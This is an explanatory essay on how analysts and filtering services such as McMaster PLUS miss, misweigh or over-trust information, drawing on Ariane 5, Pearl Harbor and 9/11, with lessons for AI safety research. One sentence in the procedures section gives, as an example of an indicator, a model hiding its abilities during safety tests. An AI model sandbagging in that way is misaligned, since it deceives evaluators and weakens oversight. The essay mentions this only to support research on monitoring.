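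Other errors came from inaccurate reports. Participants 6 and 7 both read a translated article that wrongly reported that the guidance units had reset themselves in mid-flight, and a later article that correctly reported that they had sent diagnostic data. Participant 6 repeated the wrong explanation and showed no sign of noticing the conflict, having read the second article with a different question in mind. Participant 7 noticed the conflict and chose the later article, which was untranslated and came from a better source, but overlooked the support for that choice in a third article they had already read.

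Outdated reports were the hardest to guard against, because they had been accurate when they appeared. On 5 June 1996 a newspaper quoted a project scientist who called the Cluster mission "dead, dead, dead". A month later there were reports that one satellite might be rebuilt, and in April 1997 it was announced that all four would be. Participant 6 opened nothing that mentioned the change and told the researchers that the programme was over. A second article, from July 1996, had seemed to agree, but checking one source against another does not help if both are out of date.

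The date of the next launch caused similar trouble. The second Ariane 5 was due to fly in September 1996 and flew on 30 October 1997. Participant 6 gave the delay as about six months, which matched a prediction made two days after the accident. Participant 4 looked up the actual launch date, but the article they found for the original date gave May 1997, which already included months of delay. Participant 5 opened 11 documents with information about the launch and told the researchers that the date kept slipping. Participant 5 could see this trend only by reading reports from different dates.

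### When agreement is worth little

The analysts based their confidence largely on the quality of their sources and on whether those sources agreed. Participant 6, who made more inaccurate statements than anyone else, was "very confident" because "everybody agrees". None of the analysts said they were confident because they had checked for later updates.

Agreement between reports means little if they all go back to the same source, yet a claim can seem better supported each time it turns up. Analysts told Patterson and colleagues that they call this problem "creeping validity", and the researchers list it among the failures they observed. In their most detailed example, they asked participant 9 after the first briefing to show how to make the analysis more reliable. The analyst read further, corrected the cause to a software failure and found an article that seemed to confirm it, but then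 asked, "or is this the same message?" It was the November 1997 article, which participant 9 had already read twice.

Agreement between reports is weaker evidence when they have a common origin. Suppose one report in five gets a certain technical detail wrong. Three reporters who investigated independently would all get it wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If two of them copied the third, all three would be wrong 20% of the time. The reader would see three reports that agree in either case.

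### What carries over to research

An early preprint can go out of date just as the first accident reports did. A revision may correct the main result while readers who took notes on the first version keep repeating the old number. Revisions are easy to check because arXiv shows the version history on each paper's page. A later paper by another group that overturns the result is harder to find, since its title may not mention the original. Before relying on a finding, it is worth searching separately for corrections and failed replications, leaving out words that favour older work, such as the year or the name of a model that was new at the time.

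Several summaries of one experiment can also be mistaken for independent evidence. If a newsletter, two blog posts and a policy brief all cite the same test of one model, they are one piece of evidence, so the reader has to trace each claim to its data before counting sources. Papers by different groups may not be independent either, for example if they all use the same flawed benchmark.

The comparison has limits. An official inquiry report had settled the Ariane question, so later documents were usually better. Many questions in AI safety have no settled answer, and the newest paper may be the one that is wrong. The analysts also depended on other people's accounts of the accident, whereas someone who reads a research paper can often examine its methods and data. A researcher who reads only summaries depends on other people's accounts much as the analysts did.

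The analysts also had only one sitting on an unfamiliar subject, and they generally treated the task as a briefing of low importance. A researcher following a familiar field reads for years, knows which groups are careful and can return to a question next month. But a policy researcher is in a situation similar to the analysts' when a legislator asks for an answer by the afternoon.

### Analysts with AI tools

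Language models can now do some of this searching and reading. In *VisPile* (Coscia and Endert, 2025), six professional intelligence analysts tried a program that uses a model to find, group and summarise documents, testing it on 845 news reports about a kidnapping on a fictional island. They quickly found and compared relevant groups of documents. The study collected their feedback but did not test whether the program made their conclusions more accurate. The program also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models.

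VisPile extracts factual claims from the documents, merges duplicates and links each claim to every document that contains it. This would have helped the Ariane analysts who forgot where they had read things. But it also treats the number of supporting documents as a rough sign that a claim is trustworthy. Five articles based on one press release would count as five supporting documents, so VisPile could make creeping validity worse.

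In *Drowning In Data* (2026), an opinion article in Small Wars Journal, former senior intelligence analyst Jared Martin proposes that AI screen incoming material and pass on only what exceeds a preset relevance threshold. That would save a lot of reading, but it would also move more of the selection to a stage the analyst can't see. The Ariane analysts could have scrolled back through the titles they had skipped, but they had no way to notice the 29 high-profit documents that their searches left out.

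People also tend to accept a machine's answer when checking it takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Professional background may reduce this tendency. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, their odds of following it were about 60% lower (plausible range 20% to 80%). Neither experiment involved analysts reading long reports.

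*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), a research note in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because the writing sounds authoritative. Human writing can mislead in the same way. Participant 7 said the wrong account of the guidance failure "sounds good", and would probably have believed it if other reports hadn't contradicted it.

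## Warnings that were received and not acted on

The Ariane analysts missed documents because they never opened them or their searches left them out. Larger intelligence failures have happened even though someone had the relevant report. Two of the most closely studied preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 and al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001. In both cases, the warnings had been collected, and the failure came when a reader had to decide how much a report mattered and who else should see it.

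### Pearl Harbor

*Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, tries to explain why the United States was unprepared despite having so many warnings. American codebreakers were reading top-secret Japanese messages, and Washington could predict most of Tokyo's diplomatic moves. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. The US Army had translated this message by 9 October. Intelligence officers in Washington read it, but nobody sent it to the commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short. Very few people were allowed to see such messages, because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned they were broken.

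The commanders at Pearl Harbor received a general warning. On 27 November 1941 the Navy told Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, to expect a Japanese attack within days, and named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo among the likely targets. General Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, thought sabotage was the main danger and had aircraft parked close together so that they were easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, two radar operators saw a large formation of aircraft almost an hour before the first bombs fell. The officer they telephoned was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry.

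Wohlstetter called the reports that pointed to the real attack on Pearl Harbor "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or conflicting reports around them "noise". History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that other intelligence suggested Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard, and planners could hardly believe that Japan would start a war it had no hope of winning. More reports of the same kind would probably have added to the confusion.

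Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Japanese aircraft carriers stopped transmitting, and American naval intelligence assumed that they were in home waters. Their silence was one of the best clues to the attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modeled the case mathematically and found that the silence carried considerable information. They also argue that each possible attack was fairly unlikely but would have done so much damage that even a low probability was worth reporting to decision-makers.

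### The summer of 2001

US agencies received an unprecedented number of terrorist threat reports in the spring and summer of 2001, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. On 24 May alone, officials dealt with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a possible cell in Canada. CIA staff chose six to eight short articles for the president's briefing each day, and more than 40 of the articles they chose between 20 January and 10 September were about Osama bin Laden. Few of the threat reports gave a time, place or method, and most suggested targets overseas. The Commission could not tell whether the reports concerned the September attacks.

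Individual officers held more specific information:

| Information | Who had it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000: the al-Qaeda suspect Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | CIA's Bin Ladin unit | Several people opened the cable, but the officer on the case had moved to other work and nobody acted |
| January 2001: a planner of the bombing of the USS *Cole* had been at a meeting with Hazmi's companion, Khalid al-Mihdhar | CIA | The CIA put it in internal reports that FBI investigators could not see |
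| July 2001: bin Laden might be sending students to US flight schools (the Phoenix memo) | FBI headquarters and two agents in New York | Managers at headquarters never saw it, and New York took no action |
| 6 August: bin Laden was determined to strike in the US | The president and a handful of officials | The version for a wider group left out the details, and no meeting followed |
| 23 August: an Islamic extremist was learning to fly a Boeing 747 | CIA director George Tenet | Tenet saw it as an FBI case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House |
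| 28 August: "Mukhtar", a man linked to attack planning, was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed | CIA's Bin Ladin unit | Nobody connected it with the spring's reports about Mukhtar |

Mihdhar and Hazmi became hijackers. On 11 June 2001, a CIA analyst and two FBI analysts met the FBI agents in New York who were investigating the *Cole* bombing and showed them photographs of Mihdhar's meeting. The CIA analyst knew that Mihdhar had a US visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody asked about this and the analyst did not volunteer it. The analyst later explained that CIA analysts were not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. One of the FBI analysts had assumed that a colleague with answers would offer them. Mihdhar received a new visa on 13 June and flew to New York on 4 July.

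On 21 August an FBI analyst, who had been asked to reread the old cables in her free time, realised what they meant. On 28 August a colleague sent the New York office a request to find Mihdhar, but labelled it "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. The search went to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. A more experienced agent wanted to help, but the analyst's colleague said that legal rules barred criminal investigators from the search. Everyone involved misunderstood the rules, which would have allowed the agent to help.

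In the Phoenix memo, an FBI agent in Arizona reported that many people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools there. The agent recommended that the FBI list and contact the schools, discuss the theory with other intelligence agencies and seek access to applicants' visa information. Nobody acted on the recommendations. The next month, agents in Minneapolis investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a 747. They suspected a hijacking plan, but headquarters thought the evidence too weak for a special warrant to search Moussaoui's computer. The 9/11 Commission did not believe that acting on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously.

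Summaries also left out important details. On 4 September FBI headquarters sent other agencies the facts about Moussaoui without the case agent's judgment that Moussaoui planned to hijack an aircraft. The more widely circulated version of the 6 August article had the same title but omitted the mentions of hijackings and of about 70 FBI investigations related to bin Laden. The Commission's chapter *Foresight — and Hindsight* notes that the intelligence agencies produced no national estimate on terrorism, a broad assessment comparable to a major review article, between 1997 and the attacks.

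### The price of greater alertness

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can eliminate failures to act on warnings, because evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Taking every warning more seriously would not necessarily have helped the agencies. A more sensitive warning system misses less but produces more false alarms, and people who have heard too many false alarms stop listening.

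In 1973 the Israeli command thought an Arab attack was more likely in May than in October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers. In October he was rightly worried but could not persuade his colleagues, and Egypt and Syria attacked.

Betts also repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950, assured worried colleagues every year that there would be no war, and was wrong only twice. Like a filter that rejects everything, the official was almost always right but useless as a source of warning.

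The standard rule is to act on a warning when the probability of the event is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* applies this rule to weather warnings. If reading an item takes one hour and missing an important one wastes fifty, the threshold is 1 divided by 50, or 2%. A reader who opens items with exactly a 2% chance of being important will, on average, read 49 unimportant ones for each important one and break even.

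Suppose that 1,000 items arrive in a month and 5 of them are important, a base rate of 0.5%. Reading everything would take 1,000 hours and save 250 hours, so the reader first filters by title, either strictly or loosely. The figures below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern: each additional important item is harder to find than the last.

| Filter | Important items read | False alarms | Hours spent reading | Hours saved by not missing items | Net hours gained |
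|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 of 5 | 20 | 23 | 150 | 127 |
| Medium | 4 of 5 | 60 | 64 | 200 | 136 |
| Loose | 5 of 5 | 300 | 305 | 250 | −55 |

The medium filter is best, although it produces 15 false alarms for each important item and still misses one important item in five. Switching from strict to medium adds 41 items, one of them important, so each added item has a 2.4% chance of being important and is barely worth reading. Switching from medium to loose adds 241 items, also with one important item among them, so the chance is only 0.4%. Someone who uses the medium filter will therefore still miss an important item every month, which supports Betts's argument that some failures are unavoidable.

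The rule assumes that reading an item is enough to prevent the loss, but several people opened the cable about Hazmi and the warning still was not acted on. If the reader recognises an important item only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4%. The threshold would fall to 0.02% if a miss lost 5,000 hours instead of 50, and all 1,000 items would then be worth reading. About six people working full time would have to divide the reading.

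False alarms do more harm when one person filters for others. Roulston and Smith show that if people are less likely to heed warnings after false alarms, the best threshold for warning them is higher than the simple rule gives. Research on tornadoes suggests that the effect is real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports a finding that deaths and injuries rise significantly where more warnings are false. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the US National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent. A colleague who forwards every paper that might matter risks making readers complacent too.

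### Why the signals look clearer afterwards

The 9/11 Commission received more than 2.5 million pages of documents and, unlike officials in the summer of 2001, knew which names to look for in them. If an office receives 50 equally worrying memos and one of them concerns a real plot, officials at the time should give each memo a 2% chance of being that one. A later inquiry picks out the memo that mattered, and it looks like an obvious warning because readers no longer see it among the other 49.

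Hindsight also changes what a document seems to mean. The Phoenix memo now reads like a prediction of the September 11 attacks, though its author was mainly worried that someone would put explosives on an aircraft. The danger also looked smaller before the attacks, when al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote about the psychology of analysis, argued in *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999) that most pieces of evidence fit several pictures, and that analysts usually form a picture first and then choose the pieces that fit it. He was objecting to the idea that each report has one proper place in a picture, which people often imply when they describe warnings that weren't acted on as a failure to connect the dots.

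The choice of cases adds to the distortion. As Baron and Hershey (1988) point out, governments rarely set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. An episode of the US Army War College's podcast War Room with Betts describes intelligence successes as far more numerous than failures but less noticed. Failures alone can show how a warning was lost, but not how often the same habits worked. A researcher who reviews only the important papers they missed will likewise end up with a filter that lets too much through, so they should also count the papers they skipped without harm.

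One partial remedy is to argue for the other outcome. The National Academies describe a procedure that required physicians to give reasons against their favoured explanation, which helped them make better use of what they knew. For a missed paper, this means asking why a sensible reader would have skipped it at the time.

### Procedures, and what tests of them found

Intelligence services use several procedures to make these judgments less dependent on mood and memory. In the first, a decision-maker writes down in advance a few priority questions whose answers would change a decision. Analysts check new reports against that list and revise it at fixed intervals. The wording of the questions affects what analysts look for. In April 2001 the FBI asked all its field offices for anything on current "Sunni extremism", which was too broad to direct anyone's attention. In May a CIA officer reread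 the cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi with a narrower question about Southeast Asia in mind. The officer saw the links to the United States but never asked whether the two men were in the country.

To prepare for a possible event, an analyst lists indicators, the things that would probably happen first, and assigns people to watch for them. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not done this for attacks with hijacked aircraft. One obvious indicator would have been suspected terrorists training to fly large jets, and both the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui case would have come close to matching it. An AI researcher might ask whether models can hide their abilities during safety tests, and an indicator might be a model that scores lower when it can tell it is being tested. A paper that reported such a result would then be worth reading, even if its title were dull.

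Many intelligence services also give each report two grades, a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. Separate grades help the reader remember that a reliable source can pass on a mistake and an unreliable one can be right. If a careful laboratory reported a surprising result that nobody had repeated, the laboratory would get a high grade and the result a middling one.

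Researchers have tested structured analytic techniques more closely. These are step-by-step methods for weighing evidence, and US law has required intelligence agencies to use them since 2004. The best known is Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it.

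ACH ignores supporting evidence in the final count, so it can give odd results. Suppose four facts strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, while explanation B has almost no support and one fact weakly contradicts it. If a strong contradiction counts as two points and a weak one counts as one, ACH ranks B above A.

The US government's 2009 handbook called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) highly effective for large amounts of data but cited no evidence for this. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment in which 50 British analysts were randomly assigned either to learn and use ACH or to work as they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four groups a detained person belonged to from 12 pieces of evidence. Those who used ACH were no more accurate, and their reasoning was less consistent.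 Most of them also ignored the instruction to count only contrary evidence.

The trial was small, and its analysts averaged just over a year's experience. In the comparison group, 80% of the analysts drew up a similar table unprompted, so the trial partly compared ACH with something close to it. But later experiments have not supported the method either. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used evidence of varying reliability and again found no advantage for ACH. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) found that the ACH table did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to rely on evidence for a favoured explanation. However, most of the Dutch military analysts tested did not show that bias in the first place.

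A simpler step worked much better. In a second analysis of the British trial, researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by more than half. So asking two or three colleagues for separate estimates before they discuss a paper is probably a better use of time than filling in a table alone.

### More information about the same horses

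Reading more about a question can also make a person surer without making them more accurate. Heuer's main example is an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic. Eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from past records, each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they would most like to have from a list of 88 facts about a horse, such as the weight it would carry. They then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races, first with 5 facts per horse and then with 10, 20 and 40.

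Collins reports in *Additional information* that the handicappers picked 17% of the winners whether they had 5 facts or 40, but the share they expected to pick rose from 19% to more than 30%. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have picked 10%.

The experiment is well known, but it was small, and Slovic was still running it when he described it to investment researchers in a May 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Heuer cites an unpublished manuscript. In an extract that Big Al (2020) posted as *Study of Horse Handicappers*, Slovic called the flat average "somewhat misleading", because three handicappers got worse with more facts, two improved and three stayed about the same. With 40 races each, a handicapper would pick about seven winners, so a difference of two or three could easily be luck. The whole group made 320 predictions at each level of information,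 which gives the 17% success rate a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

The design also made a flat result more likely, because the handicappers chose the most useful facts first and the later ones had less to add. They always judged each race with 5 facts before they saw more, so some of the extra confidence may have come from going over the same race repeatedly. A less noticed finding in Slovic's talk is that when the handicappers judged the same race twice, their rankings were less consistent with 40 facts than with 5.

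Other experiments support the main result about confidence. Heuer describes one in which 32 psychologists read a patient's case file in four parts and became much more confident but hardly more accurate. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) found in three studies that more information raised confidence more than accuracy. But in a 1986 experiment, people with more information made better predictions and were less overconfident.

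Heuer explains that new information helps most when it corrects a key fact or changes the reader's understanding of how the facts fit together. More detail on points the reader has already considered mostly adds confidence. A researcher can check for this by writing down an answer and a probability after reading the first few good papers on a question. If the next five papers raise that probability but contain no new data and answer no objection, the researcher has little reason to be surer.

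## A Canadian service that filters medical journals for doctors

Doctors have to act on a literature they have no time to read. PubMed, the free US index of biomedical research, gains almost a million articles a year, and only a handful should change how any one doctor treats patients. The Health Information Research Unit at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, looks for those articles on doctors' behalf through its Premium LiteratUre Service, known as McMaster PLUS. This is literature surveillance, which means continuously monitoring new publications for other people under fixed rules. The unit publishes its rules and many of its counts, so outsiders can estimate how much reading the service saves and how much it misses.

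### From the journal to the inbox

The unit watches about 125 journals, which it picked after appraising more than 800. *The McMaster Health Information Research Unit* (Lokker, McKibbon and colleagues, 2024) describes how it filters their articles. Each night a program searches the new articles for combinations of words and index terms that are typical of sound studies. To develop these searches, staff classified 49,028 articles from the year 2000 by hand, then tested thousands of combinations to see which picked out the sound studies. A machine-learning model scores the title and abstract of every article the search returns, and removes those unlikely to pass.

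Research associates trained in study methods then appraise the remaining articles against written criteria for each kind of study. A trial of a treatment must have assigned patients at random, followed them up adequately and reported clinically important outcomes. Under the criteria in the journal Evidence-Based Medicine, a systematic review, which gathers all the research on a question by a stated method, must state its topic, where the reviewers searched and what they included or left out. Different appraisers usually reach the same verdict. *A Deep Learning Approach to Refine the Identification of High-Quality Clinical Research* (2021) reports agreement above 0.80 for every category of article, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A clinician who knows research methods then checks the appraisals.

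An article can pass all this and still be useless to most doctors, so the unit separately asks practising clinicians how relevant it is. The associates tag each article with the specialties it concerns, from a list of 63. At least four clinicians in each of those specialties, from a pool of about 6,000, get an email asking them to rate the article from 1 to 7 for relevance to their practice and for newsworthiness, meaning whether it would be new to their colleagues. According to the McMaster Health Information Research Unit's *Overview of the article selection (CAP), rating (MORE™), and dissemination*, the service waits for at least three ratings per specialty, then sends out the article if the averages in any one specialty reach 4 on both scales. On its page for physician raters, the unit tells them to expect no more than four articles a month.

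Subscribers get alerts for their own specialty and can raise the rating cut-offs. In the service's early years, a doctor who asked only for articles rated 6 or higher on both scales could expect one or two a month. More than 250,000 people have registered for the services that draw on PLUS, including over 25,000 in 2023.

### How much reading the filter saves

The number needed to read depends on where the reader starts and what counts as a find.

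| Starting point | What counts as a find | Articles read per find |
|---|---|---|
| All articles in more than 110 journals, early years | Sound methods | about 17 |
| All articles in 57 journals | Sound methods and clinically important | 13 |
| Results of the nightly search, 2019 | Meets the appraisal criteria | 4.6 |
| After the first machine-learning model, 2021 | Meets the appraisal criteria | 3.7 |
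| After the current model | Meets the appraisal criteria | 3.0 |
| All articles in more than 110 journals, early years | Rated at least 6 on both scales in the reader's specialty | about 2,000 to 4,000 |

The first and last rows come from the same stream of about 50,000 articles a year, of which about 3,000 had sound methods. If the service had judged only methods, a doctor would still have had about 60 articles a week to read. Most of the saving comes from the clinicians' ratings and from matching articles to specialties.

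The figure of 13 comes from *An evidence rating service provided valid correlates of the clinical importance* (Haynes, Budhram and colleagues, 2019), which found that 2,638 of 34,232 articles met both standards. The number of qualifying articles in a journal had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of times DynaMed, an online medical textbook, cited that journal. This is weaker support for the ratings than it looks, because DynaMed's editors receive PLUS alerts themselves, and a journal that publishes more will tend to score higher on both measures. The correlation with journals' impact factors, a measure of prestige based on citations, was only 0.68, so a doctor who read just the famous journals would miss a fair number of qualifying articles.

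### What the machine-learning model missed

The unit trained its first model on the staff's past verdicts. Lokker, Abdelkader and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting efficiency in a clinical literature surveillance system with LightGBM*, set it to keep 99% of the articles that met the criteria and accepted however much appraisal work that saved. In spring 2021 they tried it on 5,253 new articles without telling the appraisers its predictions. The model passed 2,856 articles, about 777 of which met the criteria. Staff also appraised a random 584 of the 2,397 it rejected and found four that should have passed. The appraisers needed details from the full text to judge those four, and the model was given only the title and abstract.

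The headline recall of 99.5% includes those four misses but is correct only if the 1,813 unread rejects contained no good articles. If good articles were as common in the unread rejects as in the sample, the model missed about 16 in all and its recall was 97.9%. Lokker and colleagues give the same figure after a statistical correction.

The unit began using the model that May. Over the next ten months it removed 11,776 of the 25,867 articles that the searches returned. At five minutes each, this saved 981 hours of staff time. If the model missed good articles at the same rate as in the sample, it also removed about 80 of them, or one for roughly every 12 hours saved. That estimate is based on only four cases and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Whether the time saved was worth the loss depends on which articles were removed. The abstracts of major trials usually describe their methods,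 so those trials were probably not among the losses.

A newer model, built on a language model for biomedical text, now does this job and cuts the manual work by about 60%. The unit has moved more cautiously with general-purpose models, and by 2024 it had only piloted AI-written summaries. *Zero shot interpretable biomedical literature appraisal* tests GPT-4o and o3-mini on 800 articles from McMaster's databases, either independently or as a check on a smaller model's appraisals. Both models are now well behind the best available. Zhou's McMaster thesis, *Generative large language models for transparent artificial intelligence in clinical research* (2025), studies using generative models to explain appraisals as well as make them.

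### The flood of COVID-19 papers

In March 2020 the unit began to cover COVID-19 articles from every journal in PubMed, not just the journals it had chosen. The number needed to read after the nightly search rose from 4.6 in 2019 to 7.1 in 2020. The spring 2021 test shows where the extra work came from. The shares of good articles and the figures without the model are calculated from the error rates that Lokker and colleagues report.

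| Articles in the test | Number | Share meeting the criteria | Number needed to read without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, any journal | 3,317 | about 4% | about 24 | 10.3 |
| Other subjects, mostly chosen journals | 1,936 | about 33% | about 3 | 2.2 |
| All | 5,253 | about 15% | about 6.6 | 3.7 |

In spring 2021, the staff would have had to read 6.6 articles for each good one without the model, compared with 3.7 with it. Lokker and colleagues compare the 3.7 with the 2019 figure of 4.6, which understates the improvement because the stream of articles had become much worse since then.

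The COVID-19 papers had a lower base rate because researchers wrote many of them in a hurry and because the unit had stopped selecting journals for this one subject. We can't separate the two effects with these data. Choosing journals is an easy filter to overlook because it happens once and then takes no further work, but it may account for a large part of the difference between reading 3 articles and reading 24.

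### The trial in Northern Ontario

*McMaster PLUS* (Haynes, Holland and colleagues, 2006) reports a cluster-randomised trial of the service with 203 physicians in Northern Ontario, where many doctors work far from a medical library. Both groups could use the same virtual library, which gave them round-the-clock access to databases, journals and textbooks (Holland, 2018). One group also got PLUS alerts and a searchable database of past alerts. The other got a passive guide to evidence-based literature instead.

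Physicians with alerts logged in to the library 0.77 more times a month than the others. The share who used the service in a given month was 57% higher in relative terms, with a plausible range of 12% to 123%. When the others later got the alerts, their use rose to about the same level, which makes it more likely that the alerts caused the difference.

The trial's main outcome was use of the library. It did not test whether the physicians made better decisions or had healthier patients. An email with a link to a library is likely to increase visits whatever the library contains. The physicians' ratings of usefulness did not differ between the groups. *“Push” versus “Pull” for mobilizing pain evidence into practice* (2012), the plan for a later trial with PLUS, cites the 57% increase but lists the field's reliance on such stand-in measures as a weakness.

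Haynes, Cotoi and colleagues (2006) report in *Second-Order Peer Review of the Medical Literature for Clinical Practitioners* that 88 of 98 registered physicians used the service over 18 months, about twice a month each. Like an AI newsletter's subscriber numbers and open rates, these figures show that people want the service, but they don't measure whether it leaves them better informed.

### How quickly online textbooks add new evidence

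Many doctors skip the alerts and consult a point-of-care reference work, an online textbook for quick use while treating a patient. They then rely on its editors to have read the new research. *Speed of updating online evidence based point of care summaries* (Banzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2011) tracked 128 systematic reviews, checking every month whether five leading reference works had cited them. McMaster-style surveillance journals had selected the reviews, or Cochrane, an international network for such reviews, had flagged them as having new conclusions.

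DynaMed took a median of 7.7 weeks to cite a review, and EBM Guidelines took 42. UpToDate, eMedicine and Clinical Evidence cited reviews too slowly for the researchers to calculate a median within the study period. After nine months, DynaMed had cited 87% of the reviews and each of the others had cited less than half, though all of the publishers advertised regular updates.

Rival editors objected that speed was the wrong test. Replying to the study, Ebell, Kouimtzi and Young (2011) wrote that their product, Essential Evidence Plus, cited only 42 of the 128 reviews. Their editors had looked at almost all the rest within two months and left most out because those reviews would not change what many doctors do. One omitted review found that a standard treatment for sleep apnoea works, which doctors already believed. The editor of Clinical Evidence replied that its authors and expert reviewers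 took longer because they weighed each new study against the old ones. Banzi and colleagues had already conceded much of this, since a citation count can't show whether an editor understood the review or changed any advice.

If a review isn't cited, the editors may therefore have missed it, or they may have read it and judged it unimportant. Readers can't tell which unless the editors publish a list of what they rejected.

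*How Current Are Leading Evidence-Based Medical Textbooks* (2012) compared the textbooks' advice with newer findings in PLUS. Of 200 topics, a newer article disagreed with the textbook's treatment advice on 23% in DynaMed, 52% in UpToDate, 55% in PIER and 60% in Best Practice. One trial from November 2009 found that a procedure to widen narrowed kidney arteries did harm. PIER updated its page on the subject a month later but left the trial out, so a recently updated page can still miss recent research.

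These percentages probably overstate the danger, because a single article seldom justifies new advice. Clinicians gave a newsworthiness score of 6 or more to only 9% of the 406 newer articles that reported a benefit from a treatment. The study also came from McMaster, which sells its service to textbook publishers and so gains if textbooks look out of date. But access to PLUS alone wasn't enough, since DynaMed and PIER both used it and PIER did more than twice as badly as DynaMed.

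Official guidelines are slower still. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* (2025) examined 22 new treatments that German cancer guidelines added between 2022 and 2024. Recommendations based on large final-stage trials came an average of 1.7 years after the trial results were published, and those based on earlier-stage trials took three years.

### Living systematic reviews

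An ordinary systematic review starts to go out of date before it is published. *Publication lag in interventional, RCT-based meta-analyses within top-tier general medical journals* (2026) notes that Cochrane's standards allow up to 12 months between the last search for studies and publication, with a target of six. The James Lind Library repeats an estimate that about 7% of the clinical conclusions of systematic reviews change each year. If that rate held steady, about 30% of them would have changed after five years.

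In a living systematic review, researchers keep the same question and criteria but repeat the search on a schedule, often monthly, and add any new studies to the existing analysis. Each update is much less work than a new review, but the updates continue indefinitely. Retesting the data after every new study also gives researchers more chances to find a significant result by luck, so they need a stricter threshold or a rule for when to change their conclusions.

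DynaMed's editors tried a similar approach for diseases with little new research. They retrieved 91,009 articles, ranked them with McMaster's first model and read only the top 9%, or 8,406 articles. They used 576 of these to update 241 topics, about one for every 15 they read. Nobody knows how many useful articles were among those they didn't read.

This kind of work can miss many relevant studies. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (2026) lists one retrieval system with 88% precision but only 40% recall, which means it missed three in five relevant studies.

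### What AI safety could copy

The first argument against copying PLUS is that medical researchers use standard wording, while safety research has little of it. The title or abstract of a randomised trial usually identifies it as one, which makes it easy for software to find. In an earlier study that Lokker and colleagues discuss, a set of models found rigorous treatment studies with 74% precision and 86% recall, but had only 37% precision and 63% recall on clinical articles in general. In safety research, an experiment on a language model, a legal analysis and an essay on deceptive AI may have almost no vocabulary in common. Medical abstracts used to be less uniform too. In the 1980s the unit's founder, Brian Haynes, and colleagues petitioned journals to make authors state their question, design, findings and conclusions.

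Safety researchers also have no equivalent of the 125 journals, so a service for them would be more like the COVID-19 stream than the ordinary stream. A list of known organisations would be a poor substitute for the journals, because it would leave out most of the recent conference papers.

The difference in what readers need may matter most. A doctor loses little by missing a weak study, because it shouldn't change how they treat patients. A safety researcher may want to see a rough experiment or a speculative argument early, to test it or build on it. Strict criteria for methods would remove many of these. Such criteria would be much more suitable for a policy adviser who needs reliable findings than for a researcher looking for ideas.

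Disagreement about relevance is a smaller obstacle than it seems. PLUS sends out an article if a single specialty rates it highly, so surgeons and psychiatrists don't have to agree. A safety service could collect separate ratings from people who work on interpretability, misuse or regulation, and let subscribers choose whose ratings to follow. Agreement about methods is harder to get, but the criteria could differ by type of work, as they do in medicine. An experiment might have to name the exact model version, include a comparison and report enough runs to show how much the results vary. A conceptual essay would go straight to the raters, labelled as not screened for methods.

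The newsworthiness scale would need to change. Clinicians rated systematic reviews as more relevant than single studies but less newsworthy, and a successful replication would probably score low on newsworthiness too. Yet replications are among the most useful things to read in a field with few settled results. Raters could instead score how much a paper should change a colleague's confidence in a claim.

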